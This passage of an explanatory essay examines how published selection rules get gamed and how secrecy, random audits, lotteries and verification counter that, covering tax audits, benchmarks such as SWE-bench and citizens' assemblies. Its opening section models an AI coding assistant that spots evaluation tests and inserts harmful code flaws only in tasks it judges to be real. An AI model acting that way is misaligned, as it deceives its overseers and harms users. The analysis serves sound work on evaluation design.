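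where the first factor is the chance of passing every test. This is largest when $p$ is 1/1001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing and, if released, inserts about ten flaws on average. With 10,000 tests the best rate would fall to about 1 in 10,000, so a released assistant would insert about one. Its chance of passing would still be 37%. More tests therefore limit the damage without making it more likely that the company catches the assistant.

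Partial recognition is harder to deal with. Suppose some real tasks contain a detail that never appears in a test, while the rest look just like tests. The assistant's best response may be to write safe code unless it sees that detail. It then passes every test, however many the company adds, and inserts flaws only in tasks it knows are real. If instead only some tests contain a telltale detail, a task without one probably comes from a customer. The assistant then has reason to risk inserting flaws, and the company may catch it in a test that looks real.

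Both versions assume that the company notices every flaw it tests for. If the assistant can write harmful code that looks safe to the evaluator, it can pass even a perfectly realistic test without changing its behaviour.

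## Whether the selection rule should be secret

Taxpayers who know an audit cutoff can report an income just above it, and polluters who know the monitoring calendar can clean up only on the days when someone measures. The obvious remedy is to stop publishing such things. The argument for secrecy has five premises:

1. Publishing the rule shows parties what to change.
2. They can change it cheaply.
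3. The change doesn't improve the quality, need or risk that the score is meant to measure.
4. The institution can keep the rule secret.
5. Secrecy costs less than the gaming it prevents.

Officials often claim that disclosure would enable gaming without checking whether it would. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) gives examples. New York's police department resisted releasing data on its street stops because the data would reveal where and how often officers stopped people. A spokesperson for the Baltimore County Police would not disclose the legal requirements for using a cellphone tracking device, though it is hard to see what a suspect could do differently after learning them.

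### What a party can change

Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can game decision algorithms only in a narrow range of situations. They ask how closely the inputs track what the decision maker cares about, how easily people can alter them, and whether altering them leads to wrong decisions. Many algorithms use records that the people concerned can't edit, so they can change the record only by changing the behaviour behind it. For example, someone who learns that a lender rewards a ten-year credit history can't quickly acquire one.

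Triage and audits often lack that protection because the parties write the inputs themselves. German doctors only had to report dialysis that never took place. In Colombia, scores began to bunch below the poverty threshold after the central government explained the formula to local officials. The first three premises hold in both cases. But hospitals could hardly keep a triage rule secret, because the doctors who fill in the forms need to know what counts as urgent.

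An institution can also choose inputs that are harder to manipulate. In the Kenyan phone trial, publishing the weights did much less damage to a rule designed for publication than to a standard one. Cofone and Strandburg warn that decision makers have their own interests and may cite gaming to avoid disclosure when they could have built a better rule.

### Announcing what a test will cover

Some responses to a published rule are what the institution wants. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares exams with speed traps and asks when to announce what the exam will cover.

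Suppose a syllabus has 100 topics and the exam covers 20 of them. Knowing a topic that comes up is worth 10 to a student. If the school keeps the selection secret, each topic has a 20% chance of coming up, so learning it is worth 2 on average.

| Cost of learning one topic | Topics learned if the school announces the 20 | Topics learned if the selection is secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 |

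A student who learns easily studies everything for the secret exam. A student who finds learning hard gives up, but would have learned the 20 topics on the exam if the school had announced them. In this example, secrecy produces more total learning only if more than a fifth of the students learn easily. If the secret exam covers 50 topics instead, learning any topic is worth 5, and both kinds of student learn all 100 topics.

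More generally, let a topic be worth $V$ if it comes up, let $p$ be the chance that it does, and let $c$ be the cost of learning it. Secrecy makes the student learn everything if $c < pV$. If

$$pV < c < V,$$

only an announcement produces any learning. Lazear concludes that the best policy depends on the costs of learning and of monitoring, and that schools should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning costly.

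The same calculation applies to the air monitors that sampled one day in six. If a polluter doesn't know the schedule, it will run cleanly every day when the expected penalty exceeds the daily cost of doing so. Otherwise, it may stop cleaning up altogether. Keeping the calendar secret could therefore have made the air cleaner or dirtier.

Lazear's students gain real knowledge from the topics they study. But announcing the exact questions and answers lets a student or an AI developer raise the score by memorising them.

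### Keeping the weights uncertain

Uncertainty can also stop a party from concentrating on whatever is easiest to improve. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they couldn't predict which parts the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines this idea in a model with two tasks. The agent knows which task is easier for him, but the principal, who sets the rewards, does not.

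Suppose a hospital can divide 10 units of effort between waiting times and infection control, and finds waiting times slightly easier to improve. If the regulator publishes a weight of 2 points per unit for each, the hospital puts all 10 units into waiting times and earns 20 points. Now suppose the regulator will instead pick one of the two measures at random to carry a weight of 3, and give the other a weight of 1.

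| Effort on waiting times and infection control | Points if weights are 3 and 1 | Points if weights are 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 and 5 | 20 | 20 |

Both choices earn 20 points on average, but dividing the effort equally removes the risk. A hospital that dislikes risk will move towards an equal split, while one that cares only about the average will still choose the easier task.

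The regulator has to compensate the hospital for any risk that remains. Ederer and colleagues compare simple schemes that pay a fixed amount per unit of measured performance. They prove that some published scheme does better than an uncertain one if the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if he isn't averse enough to risk, or if the principal gains too little from balanced effort. An uncertain scheme does better in other cases, for example when the agent only slightly prefers one task.

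The method may work poorly on AI leaderboards that reward first place. A developer that is behind may be willing to gamble on one group of tasks, because an average result would leave it behind anyway. The regulator in the example can announce the possible weights and their probabilities in advance and keep only the drawn weights secret.

### When people have to guess the rule

Secrets about valuable tests tend to get out. Kaplan's employees memorised questions from the GRE. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes a study by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, who found that higher stakes may lead some teachers to get exams early and teach the answers to the exact questions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German campaign that collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret credit-scoring formula of the company SCHUFA.

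People who know only part of a rule still respond to it, and Ghalme and colleagues show that their mistakes can make decisions less accurate. In the earlier contest with a true standard of 8, people would raise their scores by up to 2 points to pass, so a published threshold of 10 gave correct decisions. If the institution keeps that threshold secret and people believe it is 9.5, those who start between 8 and 9.5 raise their scores only to 9.5 and fail. Those between 9.5 and 10 think they already pass, so they don't raise their scores and also fail. The half-point mistake therefore excludes every qualified person who starts between 8 and 10.

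Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error rate under secrecy minus the error rate when the institution publishes the same rule. Let $e$ be the published rule's error rate and $E$ the share of people whose verdict changes because they have to guess. These changes can correct at most $e$ of the old mistakes, so at least $E - e$ are new ones. The price is therefore at least

$$E - 2e,$$

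and secrecy reduces accuracy whenever $E$ is more than twice $e$. The price can also be negative. Every changed verdict in this model is an acceptance that becomes a rejection, which helps if the person is unqualified.

To estimate how much secrecy reduces accuracy, the researchers used 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper. They simulated applicants who each learned the rule from a sample of earlier decisions and then changed features such as their number of credit inquiries. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few decisions, and still by about 4 points when each saw 4,096.

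With small samples, about half of the qualified applicants who would have succeeded under a published rule failed under the secret one. Prosper's records also included a social network, which the researchers used to simulate what particular users might learn from their contacts. In the simulation, one woman would have received a loan on her true details, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her details and lost the loan. Secrecy therefore favours applicants who know more people with useful information.

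The estimate depends on Ghalme and colleagues' assumption that the lender sets a strict rule as if applicants knew it exactly, then hides it. A lender that knew what applicants believed about the rule could allow for their mistakes. In Kenya, where real people responded, secrecy improved accuracy. The loan simulation is best read as a warning against hiding a rule designed for publication.

### Releasing part of the rule

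The model from Cohen and colleagues includes options between full disclosure and silence. Applicants start with shared beliefs about which rule the institution uses. The institution may then rule out some of the possible rules, but not the one it actually uses.

In one of their examples, an unqualified applicant starts at 0 and a qualified one at 0.4. The true standard is 0.3, but the institution uses a threshold of 0.5. An applicant gains 1 by passing and loses an amount equal to the distance moved. Applicants believe there is a 20% chance that the threshold is 0.1, a 10% chance that it is 0.5 and a 70% chance that it is 0.7.

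| What the institution announces | Unqualified applicant | Qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The exact threshold, 0.5 | Moves to 0.5 and passes | Moves to 0.5 and passes |
| Nothing | Moves to 0.7 and passes | Moves to 0.7 and passes |
| "The threshold is not 0.7" | Moves to 0.1 and fails | Moves to 0.5 and passes |

After the partial announcement, applicants think a cutoff of 0.1 is twice as likely as one of 0.5. Moving to 0.1 gives the unqualified applicant a two-thirds chance of passing, which is worth 0.57 after subtracting 0.1 for the move. Moving to 0.5 guarantees a pass but is worth only 0.5. The qualified applicant starts close enough to 0.5 for moving there to be worthwhile.

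In another example, keeping the threshold secret is enough to improve accuracy. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, only people above 1.9 are qualified, and the threshold is 2. Publishing the threshold gives an accuracy of 55%, because everyone above 1 raises their score to 2. If people instead believe there is a 90% chance the threshold is 1.8 and a 10% chance it is 2, only the qualified raise their scores to 2, and every decision is correct.

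Both examples depend on the institution knowing what applicants believe. Finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, although Cohen and colleagues have an efficient method for when applicants consider all the listed thresholds equally likely. The partial announcement also works by letting unqualified people put effort into reaching a threshold that doesn't count. A public authority might find that hard to defend, and applicants would probably correct their beliefs once they saw who had passed.

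Cohen and colleagues also prove a more general result for decisions based on a single test score. Announcing nothing never causes more false acceptances than publishing the exact threshold, and publishing it never causes more false rejections than any partial announcement. The choice depends on which mistake is worse. With only $k$ places and enough qualified candidates, an institution can't trade one mistake for the other so easily, because each unqualified candidate who gets a place takes it from a qualified one.

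### What a benchmark can disclose

Cofone and Strandburg object to blanket secrecy on the grounds that disclosure can be partial. An AI benchmark's operator can decide separately whether to disclose its purpose, scoring formula, test items and results.

| Information | How a developer could use it | What outsiders lose if it is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve the model at the intended work | A way to judge whether the benchmark suits their needs |
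| Scoring formula | Concentrate on the tasks with the most influence | The ability to check or dispute a ranking |
| Test items | Train the model on the answers | The ability to find faulty questions |
| Results | Infer hidden answers from repeated scores | The ability to compare models |

There is little reason to hide the rule's purpose, since a developer who pursues it makes a better model. Knowing the formula helps more with gaming, but a developer who doesn't know the test items must still prepare for a whole type of task. The operator can round the published results, as in the Ladder, so that repeated submissions reveal less about the answers. The case for secrecy is strongest for the items, because memorising an answer takes little effort and adds almost no skill.

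### How public test items leak

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can repair software. OpenAI helped create it in 2024, and developers commonly reported scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), the auditors found models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reproducing the exact fixes. This may have been unintentional, because the tasks come from the history of real software projects, and a developer who trains a model on public code can include the solutions without opening the benchmark. Removing copies of the benchmark from the training data would not be enough to prevent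 this, because the original fixes would remain.

The audit also shows that outside scrutiny can find flawed tasks. The auditors examined 138 tasks that a model had repeatedly failed and judged 59.4% of them flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular function names that the instructions didn't mention, and in 18.8% they checked for unrelated features. A model could write a correct repair and still fail such tests, or pass them by remembering the original fix. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose tasks that the model had repeatedly failed.

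Reproducing a fix proves that a model has seen it, but doesn't show how many points its developer gained. Models that scored around 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro. The newer test also has longer tasks, so leakage can't explain the whole difference. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Progress and leakage may both have contributed, but the public score alone isn't enough to tell how much each did. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro for flaws too.

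### A simulation of private benchmarks

If public test items leak, private ones should give scores that better match users' experience. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated market. Six model providers compete for 51 groups of consumers over 40 monthly rounds, and an evaluator, a regulator, the media and four types of funder also take part. Each provider's models have six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. Thirteen benchmarks weight these abilities differently, and so do the consumers.

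The researchers compared five conditions: all benchmarks public, a mixture, mostly private, all private, and private with the same ability weights as the public version. In the other private conditions, the hidden items test a somewhat different mix of abilities. The researchers ran each condition 10 times with language models making the decisions for providers, the regulator and funders, and 50 times with everyone following fixed rules.

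The outcome is the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs it matches best. When language models made the decisions, moving from all public to all private reduced the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and increased it on three (Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning). With fixed rules instead of language models, the gap shrank on nine.

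The Clinical Reasoning benchmark gives knowledge a weight of 0.65, but the simulated providers have become stronger at reasoning. With invented scores of 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning, and the remaining weight on reasoning, the public benchmark gives

$$0.65 \times 50 + 0.35 \times 80 = 60.5.$$

If the private items weight the two abilities equally, the score rises to 65, even though the model hasn't changed and its users are no happier. On a benchmark that mainly tests reasoning, the same shift in weights would lower the score.

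The consistent pattern disappeared when the private items kept the public weights. An operator should therefore check that hidden questions measure the abilities in the published description, and not assume that secrecy makes a score more valid.

The simulation gives much weaker evidence on whether secrecy deters gaming. It represents memorised answers, practice with the format and other differences between public and private items as a single change in weights. The researchers didn't prompt providers to target the hidden weights. In the fixed-rule runs, 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came from rescoring the same abilities, and very little came from providers investing differently.

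The researchers' choices also affected which benchmarks got worse. In the fixed-rule runs, the gap for Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened when the opening set included a test of specialist knowledge. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and say it does not predict any real market.

### Who sees the private items

Keeping test questions private may not hide them from the developers being tested. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it has to send the questions to the developer's servers if the model is available only there. The developer could record them, and one that tests many versions could collect more. Private testing of model variants on Chatbot Arena raised the same concern about unequal access. Contracts can forbid developers to keep the questions, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether developers comply.

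The evaluator may also have interests of its own. Dave and colleagues note that some evaluators receive payment from the providers they test or sell services to them. OpenAI plans to use privately written evaluations to avoid leakage, according to Whale Alert. If a developer controls both the model and the hidden questions, a buyer must trust that neither influenced the other.

Secrecy can also hide an institution's mistakes. ETS, for example, gave New York legislators a wrong account of its GRE question pools. Faulty tests like those in SWE-bench Verified could stay in use much longer if outsiders never saw them. An operator can publish each set of items after retiring it, which allows outside checks without helping developers prepare for the next set, but by then buyers may already have chosen models based on the faulty scores.

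## Random selection as a defence

Secret questions leak, and people can often work out a secret formula from past decisions, but the result of a lottery can't leak before the draw. An institution that selects at random can therefore publish its whole method, including everyone's chance of selection, and hide only the result. The EPA, for example, could have announced that each site would sample about one day in six without saying which days. Once polluters know the dates, a random calendar protects the air no better than a regular one.

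### How likely an audit must be

Suppose a party gains $g$ from a false report that nobody audits and loses $F$ if an audit exposes it. If the chance of an audit is $p$, lying is worth

$$(1-p)g - pF$$

on average. This is zero or less, so that lying doesn't pay, when

$$p \ge \frac{g}{g+F}.$$

With $g = 1$ and $F = 4$, a 20% chance of an audit is enough to remove the expected gain from lying. Four audits in twelve rounds give each round a one-in-three chance of an audit, so if the draw is private, each lie loses the party two thirds of a point on average. If the draw is public, the party tells the truth in the four audited rounds, lies in the other eight and gains 8 points.

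The formula assumes that an audit always exposes a lie. If audits miss half of the lies, the chance of an audit must double to 40%, so four audits in twelve rounds are no longer enough.

Another weakness of drawing exactly four rounds in advance is that after the fourth audit, the party knows the remaining rounds (1.6 on average) are safe. The auditor can avoid this by giving each round a separate one-third chance of an audit, but then the number of audits varies. There is a 7% chance of seven or more, and an office with a fixed budget may not be able to afford that many.

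### A private schedule put to the test

Burnat and Davidson ran this comparison with their simulated company that overstates its figures by 5 points. The auditor drew four of the twelve rounds at random, and the researchers varied what the company knew.

| What the company does | Runs in which it is caught | Average round of first detection | False reports left unaudited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the draw and lies only in unaudited rounds | 0 of 30 | – | 8 |
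| Doesn't know the draw and lies in every round | 30 of 30 | 2.3 | 8 |
| Guesses the draw and lies in the other rounds | 30 of 30 | 3.1 | About 5 |

The results in the last two rows were almost certain in advance. The first audit always catches a company that lies in every round. A company that guesses which four rounds will be audited and lies in the other eight escapes only if its guess is exactly right, a 1 in 495 chance. The test confirms that the company's escape depended on knowing the draw, but a company that lied in only one round would still escape two thirds of the time. Whether it would take that risk depends on the penalty for being caught, which the simulation doesn't include.

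A private draw also doesn't examine more reports than a public one. The company that lied in every round still got eight false reports past the auditor, because the simulation lets it continue after being caught. In practice, the benefit of a private draw has to come from deterring lies or from correcting them after the first detection.

Random timing doesn't help against the company that based its reports on only 100 cases, which escaped under a random schedule too.

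### Weighting the chances by what a party could gain

Giving everyone the same chance of an audit wastes effort on parties with little to gain from lying. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, developed a general method for setting unequal chances. Their example is a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without permission. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each possible violation and to a punishment. The employee knows both and chooses the violation $i$ with the highest value of

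$$p_i(A_i - x) + (1-p_i)U_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of an audit, $x$ is the punishment, and $U_i$ and $A_i$ are what the violation is worth without and with an audit, before any punishment. Setting $g = U_i$ and $F = x - A_i$ gives the deterrence formula again.

Suppose an office can audit one of three reports. A party caught lying loses 4, while a successful lie gains the first party 4 and each of the others 1. The formula requires an audit chance of at least 50% for the first party and 20% for each of the others.

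| Rule | Audit chances | Who lies |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible gain first | 100%, 0%, 0% | The second and third parties |
| Equal chances | 33%, 33%, 33% | The first party |
| Weighted chances | 56%, 22%, 22% | Nobody |

With a single audit, the weighted draw deters all three parties, but the greedy rule can't because it leaves two of them with no risk of being audited.

If a lie is worth 2 to each of the last two parties, the audit chances needed to deter every party add up to 117%, so one audit can no longer deter them all. In the model, one violator picks one target, so the auditor makes the targets equally tempting. Audit chances of about 45%, 27% and 27% give every lie an expected value of 0.36. The auditor skips any target where a lie would be worth less than that even without audits.

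A heavier punishment would lower all the required inspection probabilities, but Blocki and colleagues treat it as a loss to the auditor because a climate of fear can make a hospital's staff less productive. Choosing the punishment and the probabilities together is a hard mathematical problem, and they give an efficient algorithm that gets as close to the best solution as the auditor wants.

Reinganum and Wilde's result in favour of audit cutoffs doesn't contradict the case for random selection, because they compared cutoffs with giving every report the same chance of audit, and they didn't fix the number of audits. A weighted draw can give suspicious reports a higher chance of audit without exempting the others, and it works within a fixed number of audits.

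The auditor in the basic model can check only one target. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the method to several auditors, each able to check only some targets, and lets the punishment differ between targets. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) provides efficient audit policies but leaves open how to extend its guarantees to audits that are noisy or only partly reveal the truth. A real audit office would also have to estimate what each party could gain by lying, and those estimates may come from the parties' own reports.

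### Drawing from the top of a ranking

When parties want to be selected, a lottery can make a high score less valuable. Suppose an institution has $k$ places and draws the winners at random from the top $2k$ candidates. If a place is worth $V$, reaching the top $2k$ gives a candidate only a half chance of a place, which is worth $V/2$. If each extra point takes effort worth $a$, a candidate will therefore raise its score by at most $V/(2a)$ points instead of $V/a$.

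But the cutoff has also moved from the $k$th score to the $2k$th, where candidates' scores are often closer together. If there are twice as many candidates per point around the new cutoff, as many as before will be close enough to raise their scores above it.

In the earlier example with five cases worth 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 and two places, suppose that a case loses 40% of the value of a place for each point it adds to its score. Under the greedy rule, the third and fourth cases each gain by climbing past 8 if the others stay put. If the institution instead draws two of the top four at random, those cases no longer need to lie. The fifth case now gains by lying, because one extra point gives it a 50% chance of a place. Under the greedy rule it needed three extra points and would have lost more than the place was worth.

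The lottery also reduces the average value of the selected pair from 17 to 15, as much as the fourth case's successful lie did. Giving the first place to the best case and drawing the second from the next two would lower the average by only half a point. This partial lottery replaces one large jump in reward with two smaller ones.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, used Swiss records of unemployed people to measure how much accuracy is lost when selection is partly random. The task was to choose the quarter most likely to stay out of work for at least a year without help. Choosing strictly by predicted risk was right for about 63% of those selected. Giving half the places to the people with the highest predicted risk and filling the other half at random from those nearest the cutoff reduced this rate by only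 0.8%, because predictions near the cutoff were too poor to distinguish people well.

The researchers lost even less by drawing lots where the predictions were uncertain. They trained 11 versions of the model on different samples of the data and gave places to everyone all 11 ranked in the top quarter. They filled the remaining places by a lottery in which each person's chance depended on how many versions ranked them in the top quarter. With one type of model, this lottery decided 32% of the places and lost 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for an equally large lottery near the cutoff. None of these people could change their data in response to the rule, so the results show the loss from using a lottery but not how much gaming it prevents.

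A lottery can even improve the intake if effort raises real ability. Liu and colleagues prove that a school which uses three levels of admission probability can sometimes admit higher-scoring students than one that always takes the top applicants. In their example, a few applicants have far more skill than the rest and work harder to reach the highest level.

A lottery also favours developers who submit near-identical copies of a model. If a buyer draws five models at random from the top ten, a developer with one model in the top ten has a 50% chance of being picked. If the developer has two near-identical models in the top ten, the chance that at least one is picked rises to 78%. To prevent this, the buyer would have to draw developers instead of models, or link related entries in some other way.

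### Making the chance rise gradually

A lottery can also give every score its own chance of acceptance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows how this can stop manipulation altogether.

In their example, half of the contestants are unqualified and score 1, and the other half are qualified and score 2, the highest possible score. Acceptance is worth 1, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If Jury accepts only contestants who score 2, all the unqualified ones move to 2 and Jury accepts everyone, so half of its decisions are wrong. Accepting or rejecting everyone is no better. If Jury instead accepts every contestant who scores 2 and accepts those who score 1 with probability one half, moving gains a contestant 0.5 on average and costs 0.5, so nobody moves. Jury is then right about all of the qualified contestants and, on average, half of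 the unqualified ones, which gives an accuracy of 75%.

Jury needs chance here because it can't raise the threshold above 2. In the version with books, the attic is already full.

Random selection can spare qualified people the effort of reaching a stricter threshold, even where that threshold gives correct decisions. Braverman and Garg give an example with scores from 1 to 100, where people are qualified from 50 up and each extra point takes one third of a unit of effort. If there is one person at each score, a threshold of 52 requires two thirds of a unit from the person at 50 and one third from the person at 51, a total of 1. Suppose the decision-maker instead accepts people at 49 with probability 1/3, at 50 with probability 2/3, and at 51 or above with certainty, and rejects everyone lower. Nobody then gains by raising their score, but the expected number of mistakes is 2/3, because there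 is a 1/3 chance of wrongly accepting the person at 49 and a 1/3 chance of wrongly rejecting the person at 50.

In the general theorem, a rule's value is its accuracy minus the cost to qualified people of changing their scores. For a natural class of cost functions, at least one of the best rules gives nobody a reason to change their score. The result applies to a single score and an unlimited number of places. With $k$ places, each person's chance of selection also depends on the other candidates, so an institution can't simply copy the rule's probabilities.

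Braverman and Garg also prove that such a rule is unstable. If nobody has moved, the scores are genuine, and Jury could decide perfectly by breaking its promise and accepting only people with a score of 2. Contestants who expect this will move. Jury has the same incentive under any random rule that is more accurate than every strict one, so these rules work only if Jury can commit to the published chances.

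Commitment is harder when several colleges choose from the same applicants, because each college has little effect on how applicants behave and more to gain from picking the best ones. An applicant's chance of getting into at least one college also depends on the number of colleges, so the colleges would need to coordinate. Braverman and Garg suggest making the information noisier instead, for example by restricting what a college can see. In some of their examples, added noise improves both accuracy and fairness between groups that differ in how hard it is for them to raise their scores. A college may find it easier to keep to such a restriction than to ignore a difference in scores it has already seen.

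Another simple method, which Jain and colleagues use as an example of a fair lottery, gives each person a chance proportional to the strength of their claim. For a single place, the fourth of the five cases would have a chance of 6/35, or 17%. If it reported 9 instead of 6, its chance would rise to 9/38, or 24%. This method has no cutoff to aim for, but each extra point raises the chance of whoever reports it, so everybody will report the maximum if nothing discourages lying.

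### When the candidates are also the voters

Sometimes candidates score each other, for example when members of a group elect a committee from among themselves. A member can then improve their own chances by withholding support from strong rivals. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies this problem for candidates who care only about being selected. Each candidate may support any number of others, and the aim is to choose the $k$ candidates with the most support.

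Unless there are places for everyone, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance provably can't guarantee any fixed share of the best possible total support. To see why when there is only one place, suppose A and B support each other, nobody else has any support, and the rule picks A. If B withdraws its support for A, the rule still can't pick B, because B would then gain by withdrawing it. But B is now the only candidate with any support, so whoever the rule picks has none.

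The same is true when the rule rejects only one candidate. With three candidates for two places, the rule must leave one out, say C, when nobody supports anybody. If A and B can each choose whether to support C, there are four possible cases. In the three where C has support, the rule must select C, because the other two have none. A's choice can't affect whether A is selected, so the cases in which A is selected come in pairs, and their number is even. The same goes for B. Over the four cases, the rule therefore fills 3 places with C and an even number with A and B, which gives an odd total. This is impossible, because filling two places in each case requires a total of 8.

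Random partition avoids this problem. The institution randomly divides the candidates into two groups and fills about half of the places from each, counting only support from the other group, so a candidate's support for others never affects its own selection. Alon and colleagues prove that the winners' total support is, on average, at least a quarter of the highest possible total. If the institution uses more groups, this share approaches 100% as the number of places grows. For a single place, no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than half.

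Unlike an audit schedule, the random partition could be public before the vote, because no individual can use it to gain a place. Collusion is harder to stop, since two candidates in different groups can agree to support each other. With 100 candidates and 10 places, no rule that prevents all such deals can guarantee more than about 10.1% of the best possible total, while picking names at random guarantees 10%. Random partition also doesn't stop candidates from exaggerating their own merits, as patients and AI developers can.

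### Gaming a citizens' assembly lottery

Even when a draw is random, people can manipulate the information that determines their chances. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, by Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, gives the example of a ten-person panel on climate policy. To match the population, the panel reserves eight seats for people who are more concerned about climate change and two for people who are less concerned. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who answers truthfully has an 8/96 chance of being selected, or about 8%. If that volunteer claims to be less concerned, they compete with only four others for two seats and have a 40% chance.

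Any lottery that fills those quotas and treats members of each group alike has this problem, and the organisers can't check what volunteers really think.

Some random selection methods make gaming much worse. Leximin maximises the smallest chance of selection, then the next smallest, and so on. Suppose half of a panel must be old and half must be rural. Most volunteers are old and urban, some are young and urban or old and rural, and none are young and rural. Every old urban member would need a young rural one to balance the quotas, so the old urban volunteers have no chance of selection. If one of them claims to be young and rural, the others can get a seat, but only on a panel that includes the liar. Because leximin raises the smallest chances first, it puts the liar on every panel.

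The same can happen under Nash welfare, which maximises the product of everyone's chances of selection. Flanigan and colleagues instead propose methods that limit the highest chances. The one most resistant to lying minimises the largest chance anyone has. If the pool contains enough volunteers of suitable types, the most anyone can gain by lying under this method shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the pool, and no method in the class they studied can make it shrink faster.

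They tested the methods on eight real pools, which they enlarged by copying the volunteers. Under Leximin and Nash welfare, a person could gain a great deal by misreporting only one feature, even in large pools. Claiming the most underrepresented value of every feature also worked well and required no knowledge of the algorithm. Under the new methods, the gain from misreporting one feature fell quickly as the pool grew.

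This protection makes selection less fair. In all eight pools, the new methods gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection, which Leximin tries to avoid. Organisers can also reduce the reward for lying by recruiting more volunteers or dropping quotas for features that strongly affect who volunteers, but dropping a quota may make the panel less representative.

### Is it fair to leave it to chance?

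A candidate rejected under a highest-score-first rule can check the scores for errors, but after a lottery, an official may only be able to say that the candidate was unlucky. Jain and colleagues reply that strict rankings can be arbitrary too. If one patient has an estimated 51% chance of surviving with a kidney and another has 49%, the difference may be smaller than the error in the estimates.

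Jain and colleagues also draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argues that people can have a claim to something even when others have a stronger one. Always choosing the strongest claim ignores the rest, whereas a lottery gives each person a chance. A lottery matters more when many institutions use similar scores, since they may otherwise all reject the same people. In one of their simulations, a partial lottery that lowered expected utility by 2% reduced by more than 20% the share of people whom every institution rejected, provided there were more than two institutions.

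Brad Hooker objected that a lottery can be very unfair. If one patient will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger, the second shouldn't get it by luck. A partial lottery answers much of this objection by giving places to the clearest cases first and drawing lots only where claims are close.

Lotteries also treat identical people differently. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require the same outcome for applicants with the same features. Supporters can answer that equal chances are a form of equal treatment, and that a highest-score-first rule has to break ties too. These answers apply only where people compete for something scarce. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice because a court must decide each case on its own facts.

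The people affected also need proof that the draw was fair. An official could repeat a draw until a friend won, and the results alone would rarely expose it. For example, a company with a 20% chance of an audit in each of twelve rounds will escape all of them 7% of the time by luck. The institution can publish a numbered list of candidates, their chances and the exact procedure, then take the random numbers from a source it doesn't control, such as a state lottery held after the deadline. Anyone can then check the draw by repeating the calculation.

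Random selection also works for tax audits if the draw takes place after people have filed their returns, because the results can't leak while they are deciding what to report. Air monitoring is harder because someone has to know when to switch on the equipment. Local agencies often run the monitors and have a stake in the readings, so hiding the dates only from factories may not be enough.

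## Checking the reported inputs

Even when a random draw decides which reports an auditor opens, someone still has to check whether those reports are true. Checking takes time and money, so an institution with many claims and few inspectors has to choose which claims to check. If it chooses well, it can make honest reporting everyone's best response without checking every claim.

### Favouring one candidate

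Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, work out the best way to check reported inputs when there is a single prize. Suppose a government wants to build a hospital in the town that would use it most. Every town wants the hospital and knows how much it would use it. The government can find out only by paying for a study, which always reveals the truth. No town pays for the hospital, and the only penalty for lying is losing it.

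The government could always study the town with the highest claim and build there if the claim is true. Towns would then report honestly, but the government would pay for a study even when all the claims were low and the choice hardly mattered.

Under the favoured-agent rule, the government chooses a favoured town and a threshold in advance. It then calculates each town's net value by subtracting the cost of a study from the town's claimed value. If every town except the favoured one has a net value below the threshold, the favoured town gets the hospital without a study. Otherwise, the government studies the town with the highest net value and builds there if the claim is true.

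No town gains by lying under this rule. The other towns can never win without a study. The favoured town can, but only while all the others are below the threshold, and then its own claim makes no difference.

To set the threshold, let $t$ be the favoured town's true value and $c$ the cost of studying it. The best threshold is $t^* - c$, where $t^*$ solves

$$E(t) = E[\max(t, t^*)] - c.$$

The left side is the average value of building in the favoured town without a study. The right side is the value the government can expect if it compares that town with a rival exactly at the threshold and studies the winner. At the best threshold, the two are equal.

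Suppose there are two towns, A and B, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 10, and a study costs 0.8. Then $t^*$ is 4, so A gets the hospital without a study whenever B claims less than 4.

| Policy | Chance of paying for a study | Average value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Always build in A | 0% | 5.00 |
| Always study the highest claim | 100% | 5.87 |
| Favour A, with the best threshold | 60% | 6.08 |

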